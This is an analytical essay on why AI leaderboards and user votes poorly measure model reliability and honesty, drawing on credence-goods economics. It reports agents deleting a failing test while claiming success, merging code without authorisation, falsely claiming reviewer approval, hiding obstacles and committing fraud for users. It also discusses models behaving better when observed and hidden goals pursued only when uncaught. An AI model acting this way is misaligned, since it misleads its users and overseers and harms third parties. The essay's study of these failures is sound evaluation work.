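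The judge's accuracy also matters, and adding more sessions won't improve it. Whether an agent exceeded the request is often open to interpretation. A user who says "clean up this folder" may or may not want the agent to delete old drafts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier study of AI judges, distinguishes bias that comes from the judge's instructions from bias that comes from its own unstated preferences. Human reviewers can catch some of both if they also read sessions the judge marked harmless. If they check only the failures it flagged, they will remove false alarms but won't find the failures it missed.

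### Reliable models and popular ones

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models in the Alignment Index at launch. But in the Coding Index of 22 November, where three of the four measures depend on users' reactions, Opus 5.5 on its highest setting came second of 69 models, GPT-6.1 Sol came thirteenth, and Grok 4.7 was not in the top fifteen.

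This is weak evidence that users' approval and honest reporting are separate qualities. The Coding Index covers only coding, and it is six weeks newer, so some of the models ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol are later releases. An agent can also report its work honestly but be less good at the work. Opus 5.5 did well on both, so a developer does not have to give up one for the other.

Arena also found that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next. This could reflect greater skill as much as greater honesty, because better models fail less often and so have fewer failures to hide. Comparing how often each model admitted failure on the tasks it did not complete would help separate the two. The comparison would be imperfect, since a stronger model's failures will mostly be on harder tasks, but it would be closer to what users mean by an honest agent.

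### AutoEval, a model that votes

AutoEval predicts how users would vote, whereas the Alignment Index adds evidence that users don't have. Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026 (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026) to score new models within an hour instead of waiting days for votes.

Arena first trains a reward model on millions of past votes. To rank a new model, Arena then

1. takes a sample of real prompts and answers from recent battles;
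2. has the new model answer the same prompts in place of one of the original models;
3. uses the reward model to score both answers and turns the difference into a share of a vote;
4. combines these artificial votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates an Arena score in the usual way.

The third step uses the same kind of formula as the Arena score. If the reward model gives two answers 1.2 and 0.8, the first gets 60% of the vote and the second gets 40%. The reward model can record that one answer is slightly better, whereas a person has to choose one or call it a tie.

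Arena's reward model predicts people's votes well. Arena trained it on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models released later. Its ranking of those models had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from people's votes. It picked the higher-scoring of two models more than 90% of the time when the real gap was over 10 points, and every time when the gap was over 15. It also predicted votes 8 to 10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models used as judges.

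Those figures are less useful for comparing the leading models. Forty models make 780 pairs, and most of these are probably far apart and easy to order, so they largely determine the correlation. Most neighbours among the leading models are too close for either AutoEval or votes to separate.

More importantly, Arena checks AutoEval against votes, and none of the four steps checks whether an answer is true. If voters overlook false claims and the reward model learns to overlook them too, its measured accuracy goes up. AutoEval may therefore reproduce voters' taste for length and formatting, their dislike of being told they are wrong, and their trust in answers that sound confident. Arena can still apply style control to the artificial votes, which should remove much of the effect of length, but it has no such correction for confidence or agreement.

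However, a reward model trained on millions of votes should average out misclicks and careless votes, because these errors are mostly random. It cannot average out a mistake that most voters share.

AutoEval also makes it cheaper to choose among many versions of a model. Arena suggests using it to pick the most promising candidates before a full test with people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a 20-point spread between versions as an example. With that spread, the best of 27 versions beats the average by about 40 points, and the best of 1,000 would beat it by about 65. Few developers could test 1,000 versions on human voters, but they could with an automatic judge. They would get the full 65 points only if the judge were perfect. With an imperfect judge, some of the gain would be false, because the winner would be chosen partly for answers that benefited from the judge's errors. Meta ran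 into a similar problem with its character chatbots.

Arena has also shown that training on votes works well for winning votes. In October 2026 it described training an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, with rewards based on five million votes and on explicit rubrics. The model rose to second place in Arena's ranking of image generators. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the votes rather than the rubrics, and users may want nothing more from an image generator than images they like better. But it strengthens the concern that developers with access to Arena's votes can use them to climb its rankings.

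### Overselling in other people's coding sessions

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems' behaviour, provides an independent check on the Alignment Index. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to search 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review without permission. The sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work.

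In one session, a user wanted an agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted the test, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then announced "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. Other agents added code to the main version of a project without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. Arena's figure for deceptive completion is more than five times the overselling figure, but the two do not necessarily conflict, and their definitions differ too much to compare how honest the agents are. Transluce's figures cover only severe cases. Arena also assigns users weak models they might never have chosen, while programmers in ordinary work can pick an agent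 they trust.

The same applies to comparisons between models in ordinary coding sessions. If experienced programmers use one model for difficult projects and beginners use another for small ones, the models' rates of overselling will partly reflect the work they were given. Arena's random assignment largely avoids this problem, so its comparisons between models are more useful than its overall rates. Transluce's study still shows that overselling also occurs when programmers use agents for their own work outside Arena's platform.

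METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and used some form of deception. An agent that exceeds its permissions may have a reason to hide it, so the failures that Arena counts separately can occur together. The list can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions went smoothly or how many incidents went unnoticed.

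### Tests that create the temptation

Real sessions show what agents do in ordinary use, but they may contain few situations that tempt agents to misbehave. Researchers can create those situations and put every model through the same ones. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that asking a model what it would do in a hypothetical case isn't enough. A model may answer questions about respecting permissions very well when it has no tools, yet behave differently when it has a password and a deadline.

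*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that each contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or an information source that didn't match the request. The agents typically hid the problem. They guessed results, ran simulations they had no basis for, or used another source without telling the user. This is the same failure as deceptive completion, but here the researchers knew about the obstacle in advance, so they could tell exactly what an honest report would have included.

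*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests far more kinds of behaviour, using 904 scenarios in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight) and scheming (covertly pursuing the model's own goals). Models face conflicting instructions, get access to simulated tools and come under growing pressure over several messages. Human raters checked that the scenarios were realistic.

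Across 24 models, Petrova and Burden found a general alignment factor, meaning models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. If that also holds in real use, a low rate of false completion claims would be some evidence about behaviour that Arena doesn't measure. But this is a tendency across models, and any one model can still have a serious weakness in one area. A model may also recognise a simulated test as a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

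The three failures in the Alignment Index all concern the agent's relationship with its user. But an agent can do what its user wants, report it honestly to the user, and still harm somebody else. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested for this kind of harm with 159 scenarios based on American court cases. In each, the model had a chance to mislead someone in business but was not told to. In one, a company had paid for tests of its own product, and the model could describe them to customers as "independent".

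| What the model did for the user | Share of responses that were fraudulent |
|---|---|
| Gave advice | 3.0% |
| Drafted a message for the user to send | 14.7% |
| Acted on the user's behalf | 21.4% |

The models hid facts more often than they misstated them. Fraud rates ranged from almost zero to over 40%, depending on the model. Telling the models to obey the law lowered the rates, and telling them to maximise profits raised them. A satisfied user might approve of all these frauds, and an Alignment Index judge could correctly find no unauthorised action, false attribution or deceptive completion.

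The difference between 3% and 21% is also a reason not to judge an agent by the advice it gives in chat. A model that tells a user not to conceal a regulator's investigation from a client may omit the investigation when the model writes to the client.

### Misbehaviour that leaves no trace

Arena and Transluce can only find problems that show up in the session record. Their judges work best when an agent's claim contradicts something else in the record, such as when it says it converted all the tests after deleting one. If the agent had kept the test but changed it so that it could never fail, a judge would need to understand the code well enough to notice. A security flaw in a working program is even harder to catch, because the program may pass its tests without the user or the judge noticing anything wrong.

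Even a complete log may not show why an agent made a mistake. If an agent leaves an awkward clause out of a contract summary, the log can look the same whether the agent missed the clause or hid it. Written reasoning gives judges some help, as in Transluce's example, but if the model had reasoned differently or not at all, they would have only the summary.

Other consequences happen after the session ends. Since 27 October 2026, agents on Arena have been able to act through users' own accounts, including Gmail and Google Drive. If an agent emails a client, the record can include the email and the user's satisfaction with it, but not the money the client lost two weeks later by relying on a false sentence in it. To find that out, someone would have to follow up with the client, who has never used Arena and can't give feedback through it.

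## What buyers can and cannot select for with these signals

Buyers can only select for qualities that somebody judges. People judge a model's tone within seconds, its reliability perhaps after months, and some of its behaviour hardly ever. Economists classify goods by how soon, if ever, buyers can judge their quality, and this classification is a good guide to what a buyer can learn from a vote or a thumbs-up.

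### Before use, after use, or hardly ever

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. A shopper can see the colour of a shirt in the shop, but has to eat a restaurant's food to know how it tastes. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer often can't judge even afterwards. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the engine runs again, but not whether it needed the new part on the bill.

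Sellers seem to treat informed buyers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, so other patients' lack of medical knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

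A single AI model has qualities of all three kinds:

| Quality | When a buyer can judge it | How much of it votes and clicks pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Before paying, in a short trial | Nearly all |
| Speed | Before paying | Some, though voters may take a delay for care |
| Success at a task | After use, if the result is easy to check | The failures that users see |
| Factual accuracy | After use and at some cost, often never | The errors that voters recognise |
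| Honesty about failures | Hardly ever, without a record of what the model did | Little, because a false report can earn approval |
| Behaviour when unobserved | Hardly ever | None |

Whether a buyer can check a quality depends on the buyer as much as on the model. A programmer can run the code an agent wrote, but a shop owner has to trust that it works. The tenant with the broken boiler could ask a solicitor whether the model got the law right, but that would cost far more than the model did. For the tenant, accuracy is therefore a credence quality in practice, even though it could be checked.

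How a model behaves when unobserved belongs in the last row almost by definition, because anyone who rates an answer has looked at it. If a model works carefully when it expects someone to check and cuts corners when it doesn't, raters will mostly see the careful work.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe three ways for a seller of credence goods to cheat, and all three have counterparts in AI. The seller can do too little, like an agent that skips the tests it was supposed to run. The seller can do too much, as when a model billed by the word writes three pages where a paragraph would do. Or the seller can bill for work that never happened. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) is about this third kind, which is possible because customers pay by the token and find it hard to verify the count. The paper points out that car makers falsified emissions data despite heavy regulation, and that small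 AI providers have less of a reputation to lose.

### One bad answer in a thousand

Rare failures are hard to select against even when voters can recognise them. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rival, except that it invents a legal deadline in one out of every 1,000 answers. Voters notice the error half the time, and the model loses when they do.

Without the flaw, the model would win half of its battles against that rival. A voter notices an invented deadline in one battle out of 2,000, and the model would have lost half of those battles anyway. Its chance of winning becomes

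$$P=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)=0.49975$$

Between two otherwise evenly matched models, a one-point lead on Arena's scale raises the win rate by about 0.144 percentage points. The flaw lowers the win rate by 0.025 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 0.17 of a point. Arena shows scores in whole points, so the loss would usually not appear in the table.

Detecting the loss requires the random variation in the win rate to shrink to the same size. By the rule used earlier for small leads, 0.98/√n must equal 0.00025, which takes about 15 million votes between these two models alone. Detecting the loss 80% of the time would take about 31 million.

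Arena has nothing close to this. Its text ranking used 9.2 million votes for all its models together, and Constantin put the platform's total at more than 10 million side-by-side evaluations in June. Arena's chief executive gave a figure of 82 million votes that month. Even that would not be enough if spread over all its models, because comparing the two models through common opponents would take about 31 million votes on each.

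The number of votes rises with the square of the failure's rarity, so a failure that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many:

| How often the model fails | Cost in Arena points | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 | 17 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 | about 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | about 15 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.017 | about 1.5 billion |

Votes are an inefficient way to detect this failure because it does not affect 99.95% of battles. Voters decide those on other grounds, and the ordinary variation in their choices hides its effect on the rest. Checking answers directly for invented deadlines would take far less data. If a model invents a deadline once in 1,000 answers, checking 3,000 answers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking about 12,000 answers from each model would distinguish that model from one that fails twice as often.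 However, voters can react to a problem that nobody anticipated, which a checker would not know to look for.

The problem is worse if the flaw makes an answer more appealing. A definite deadline sounds more useful than "it depends where you live", so suppose that an answer with an invented deadline wins 55% of the battles in which nobody notices the invention. If voters notice fewer than one invention in eleven, the flaw raises the model's score. Collecting more votes would then only reduce the statistical uncertainty around Arena's incorrect ranking.

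Thumbs-up ratings could have the resolution that Arena lacks, but developers own them and buyers rarely see them. The ratings also miss the half of failures that users don't notice.

Even a rare failure can determine which model is the better purchase. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cost 23 cents more per task than Gemini 3.8 Flash and had a nearly identical Arena score. If Gemini failed on one more task in every 1,000 than Claude did, and each failure cost the buyer more than $230, Claude would cost less overall. Buyers can't tell from the Arena scores whether the two models' failure rates differ by this much, or which model fails more often.

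### The same question again

An Arena voter usually sees a model answer a question only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single answer leaves out. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked 18 models each question several times.

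The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%. All five got at least one answer right in every set, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

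These figures overstate how often leading models fail at simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly during development. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the failures matter less to a company that uses a model only for text. Some of the drop occurs because even a small error rate adds up over many tries.

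Two models with the same single-try accuracy can fail in different ways that matter to a buyer. Suppose two models each get 97% of answers right. The first always fails on the same 3% of questions. The second fails at random, so it gets any given question right ten times in a row only 74% of the time. Voters who see each question once would give both models the same score. But a company can find the questions the first model gets wrong and send them to a person, while the second model's errors could fall on any question, so someone has to check every answer.

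### What developers are rewarded for

The failures described so far are accidents that votes don't reveal. If developers respond to votes, what votes miss can also affect which failures they choose to fix. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed the general problem for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

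In a simplified version of their model, a developer divides its effort between *t*₁, making answers more appealing, and *t*₂, removing rare failures. It earns α₁ for each unit of the first and α₂ for each unit of the second, and the cost *C* depends only on the total:

$$\text{payoff}=\alpha_1t_1+\alpha_2t_2-C(t_1+t_2)$$

If α₁ is larger than α₂, moving an hour from the second task to the first raises the reward for the same total effort, so a developer that cares only about the reward will put all its effort into the first task. Suppose a month's work could either make answers appealing enough to gain 5 Arena points or remove the invented deadlines and gain 0.17. The first option gains about 29 times as many points, even if customers would benefit more from the second.

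Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when part of the job can be measured well. Similarly, if AI buyers can't measure reliability, they might get more of it by collectively giving less weight to the ranking, though no single buyer can arrange that.

When signals are coarse, a developer may find it easier to make a model seem good than to make it good. In the AlpacaEval experiment, a one-sentence request for more detail was enough to make a model seem better. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, adds that raising scores is expensive, but that it is much clearer how to do that than how to build meaningful tests.

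*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems as chatbot developers. The team gave ten leading models, acting as trainers, six days and a fixed amount of computing to turn the same raw NVIDIA model into a chatbot. People then compared the chatbots in blind battles on a small site modelled on Arena. Each trainer received the conversations and votes involving its own chatbot, with no guidance on interpreting them, and had three more days to improve it.

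In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. One trainer worked this out, concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and rewrote its chatbot's instructions and training examples to get longer answers. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and versions, although by the trainer's own measurement the reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

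Eight of the ten chatbots gained on NVIDIA's finished version, which served as a yardstick in both rounds. The largest gain, 172 points after correcting for style, went to the chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. On twelve tests of ability, the chatbot improved by only 4 points, on a scale where 0 is the raw model and 100 is NVIDIA's version. But people had good reason to dislike the 61-token answers, so much of the 172-point gain may have been deserved. The chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points without writing longer answers.

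Safety showed no consistent relationship to the votes. The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points from voters, but its score on a test of harmful help, where higher is worse, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Three other chatbots became safer on the same test. Huang, Wang and colleagues did not include a comparison group given three more days without the votes, so the experiment can't show which changes the votes caused.

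There is clear evidence that voters respond to presentation and that developers tune models to votes, as Meta did with the version of Llama 4 it sent to Arena. The claim that developers neglect reliability as a result is an inference. Testing it would require knowing how companies divide their staff and computing between appeal and reliability, which they don't publish. The inference also assumes that work on one takes away from work on the other. If the same work improves both, rewarding appeal will also make models more reliable.

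### How closely votes follow ability

More capable models generally win more votes, which is the best reason for a buyer to look at the ranking. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the chatbots' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their progress on the twelve ability tests, and correcting for style barely changed it. Ability tests correlate about as strongly with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 tests, and 0.68 between tests from different categories.

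Agreement varied a great deal from test to test:

| Test | What it measures | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, marked by an AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat prompts, marked by an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

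With only ten chatbots, a correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance, so the two mathematics results don't differ reliably from zero. The best chatbot on AIME shows how a model can do well at mathematics and badly with voters. It came eighth of ten in the votes. Its hidden reasoning was very long and sometimes reached its length limit, and it then gave people a short or forced answer.

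In the second round, the style-corrected correlation between ability and votes fell from 0.72 to 0.30. The fall could be chance, because a correlation of 0.30 among ten chatbots is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The weakest chatbot in the first round had also caught up by then, and correlations tend to shrink as competitors get closer together. The fall therefore does not prove that training on votes weakens the link between popularity and ability.

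Studies of Arena's own ranking find the same broad agreement. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found a correlation of more than 0.9 between Arena-Hard and Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models, though every test of this type agreed with Arena less closely than its makers had reported at release. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), AI judges ranked models by comparing each with a fixed opponent. On average, their rankings put about 74% of pairs in the same order as Arena did, compared with 50% for guessing.

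Some reported correlations are very weak evidence. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between its automatic test of research agents and Arena's votes on search, and negative correlations for two existing tests. The comparison covers only six models, so swapping one pair of adjacent models in the ranking would lower a perfect correlation to 0.94.

A buyer can therefore use votes to rule out weak models, but votes help much less in choosing among the few that remain, because the correlations come mostly from the differences between strong and weak models. Ability tests are also a poor way to assess most credence qualities, since a capable model can finish more tasks honestly but can also write a more convincing report of a task it didn't finish.

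### What buyers go by

If buyers simply chose the top-ranked model, use should rise steeply with rank. The available usage figures come mainly from OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many companies' models through one connection. *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), from the automated statistics blog The Stochastic Parrot, compared 26 popular models on OpenRouter over the 30 days ending on 1 November. It used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, because the blog couldn't download Arena's scores in bulk.

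The index didn't predict use. A score ten points higher was compatible with anything from half to about one and a half times the traffic. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, came fifth in traffic. The most used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored below the middle of the group but processed twice as much text as Opus 5.5.

This doesn't show that buyers ignore quality, because the comparison includes only models that reached OpenRouter's daily top 50. A low-scoring model got in only if developers liked it for some other reason, such as its price, which hides much of the expected relationship between scores and traffic. Traffic also gives the most weight to bulk work, so a company that sorts a million product reviews with a cheap model counts for far more than one that drafts a few contracts with an expensive model.

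Price doesn't explain much about usage either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic remained in high demand, while models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen handled large volumes at low prices. The study takes this as a sign that customers will pay more for important work. But cheaper models may also be worse, so the figure doesn't show how customers would react if one model cut its price.

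These patterns would fit buyers who use rankings to draw up a shortlist and then choose by price, habit and trials on their own work, but also buyers who never look at rankings. Neither study asked anyone why they chose a model, and the data don't include companies that buy directly from a developer. Still, the figures weaken the argument about effort. If rank has little influence on sales, developers have less reason to sacrifice reliability for a higher rank, although they may still want the publicity.

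### Trials, repeat custom and complaints

A company can learn far more from its own trial than from the ranking. Suppose it sends customers 100,000 answers a month, split at random between two models. One model invents a deadline once in 1,000 answers and the other does so twice, and customers notice and complain half the time. After a month, the company should have about 25 complaints about the first model and 50 about the second, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The trial needs far fewer answers than the 15 million votes required before because the company counts complaints about invented deadlines instead of asking customers which answer they liked.

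Ordinary users also find faults by using a model for long enough. Someone who reads 20 answers a day would see about seven invented deadlines in a year. If they have an even chance of noticing each one, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one that year, and can then cancel their subscription. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how this threat of lost business can keep sellers honest when no court will enforce a promise. The threat should be strong in AI because a developer who buys through a service like OpenRouter can often switch models with little work.

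But someone who reads 20 answers a day and has seen three or four mistakes from one model still doesn't know whether a rival makes fewer, because they have no count for any other model. They may decide that all chatbots make things up, which gives no developer a reason to improve. By the time they could compare two models properly, newer ones may have replaced both.

Klein and Leffler use the taste of a hamburger as an example of a quality that is hard to write into a contract, but every customer can judge it after one bite. Repeat business can discipline sellers of such experience goods. It does little for credence qualities, because a customer who never discovers a failure has no reason to leave. The company's trial has the same weakness, since both models get zero complaints if no customer recognises an invented deadline.

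Public complaint can work much faster than leaderboards or satisfaction ratings. Users' protests helped force OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. The flattery was easy to recognise, and anyone could post a screenshot. A contract summary that leaves out one clause looks normal in a screenshot, so users will not protest until someone compares it with the contract.

### Checks, guarantees and hidden goals

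When buyers can't judge a quality, economists usually look at what else would keep the seller honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that competition can, if customers are similar to one another and it is costly to get the diagnosis from one seller and the work from another. Either customers must also be able to verify what the seller did, or the seller must be liable for doing too little. AI customers differ widely, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but buyers can ask for verification and liability in a contract.

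Verification means having access to the full record of what an agent did and having someone read a random sample of it. Liability means that the developer pays when the agent's work is inadequate, as with a garage's warranty. Billing by the token creates an incentive to do unnecessary work when the agent also decides how much work a task needs. A fixed price per task removes that incentive but creates one to do too little.

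Another approach is to publish a measure of honesty where buyers will see it. *The missing column*, a May 2026 blog post by fargento, complained that launch announcements compare rival models on coding but not on lying and cheating, although tests for these exist. For example, the alignment chart in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 compared the model only with other Anthropic models. Arena's Alignment Index has since filled part of this gap.

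Developers may tune for the new number as well. A developer that games a coding test sells a model that is worse at coding than advertised, but one that games an honesty test sells a model that only looks honest, which is the failure the test was meant to detect. fargento concedes this but thinks a flawed public number is better than private ones that outsiders can't check. That seems right as long as buyers treat a good score as a reason to keep checking.

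It is also unclear which safety score a developer should publish. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how tests of agents' safety ranked the same 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22 between tests, compared with 0.73 for tests of ability. The low correlation doesn't make any of the safety tests wrong, since they measure different behaviours, but a developer that can choose which score to advertise will often find a flattering one. Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor suggests more agreement between measures, though all their categories came from a single set of scenarios.

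Buyers cannot use these signals, even together, to tell whether a model has hidden goals. Suppose a model had learned to pursue an aim of its own only when nobody could catch it. Until then, it would write the same emails and get the same votes and thumbs-up clicks as a model with no such aim. Its record in the Alignment Index would also be clean, because that index counts what agents do.
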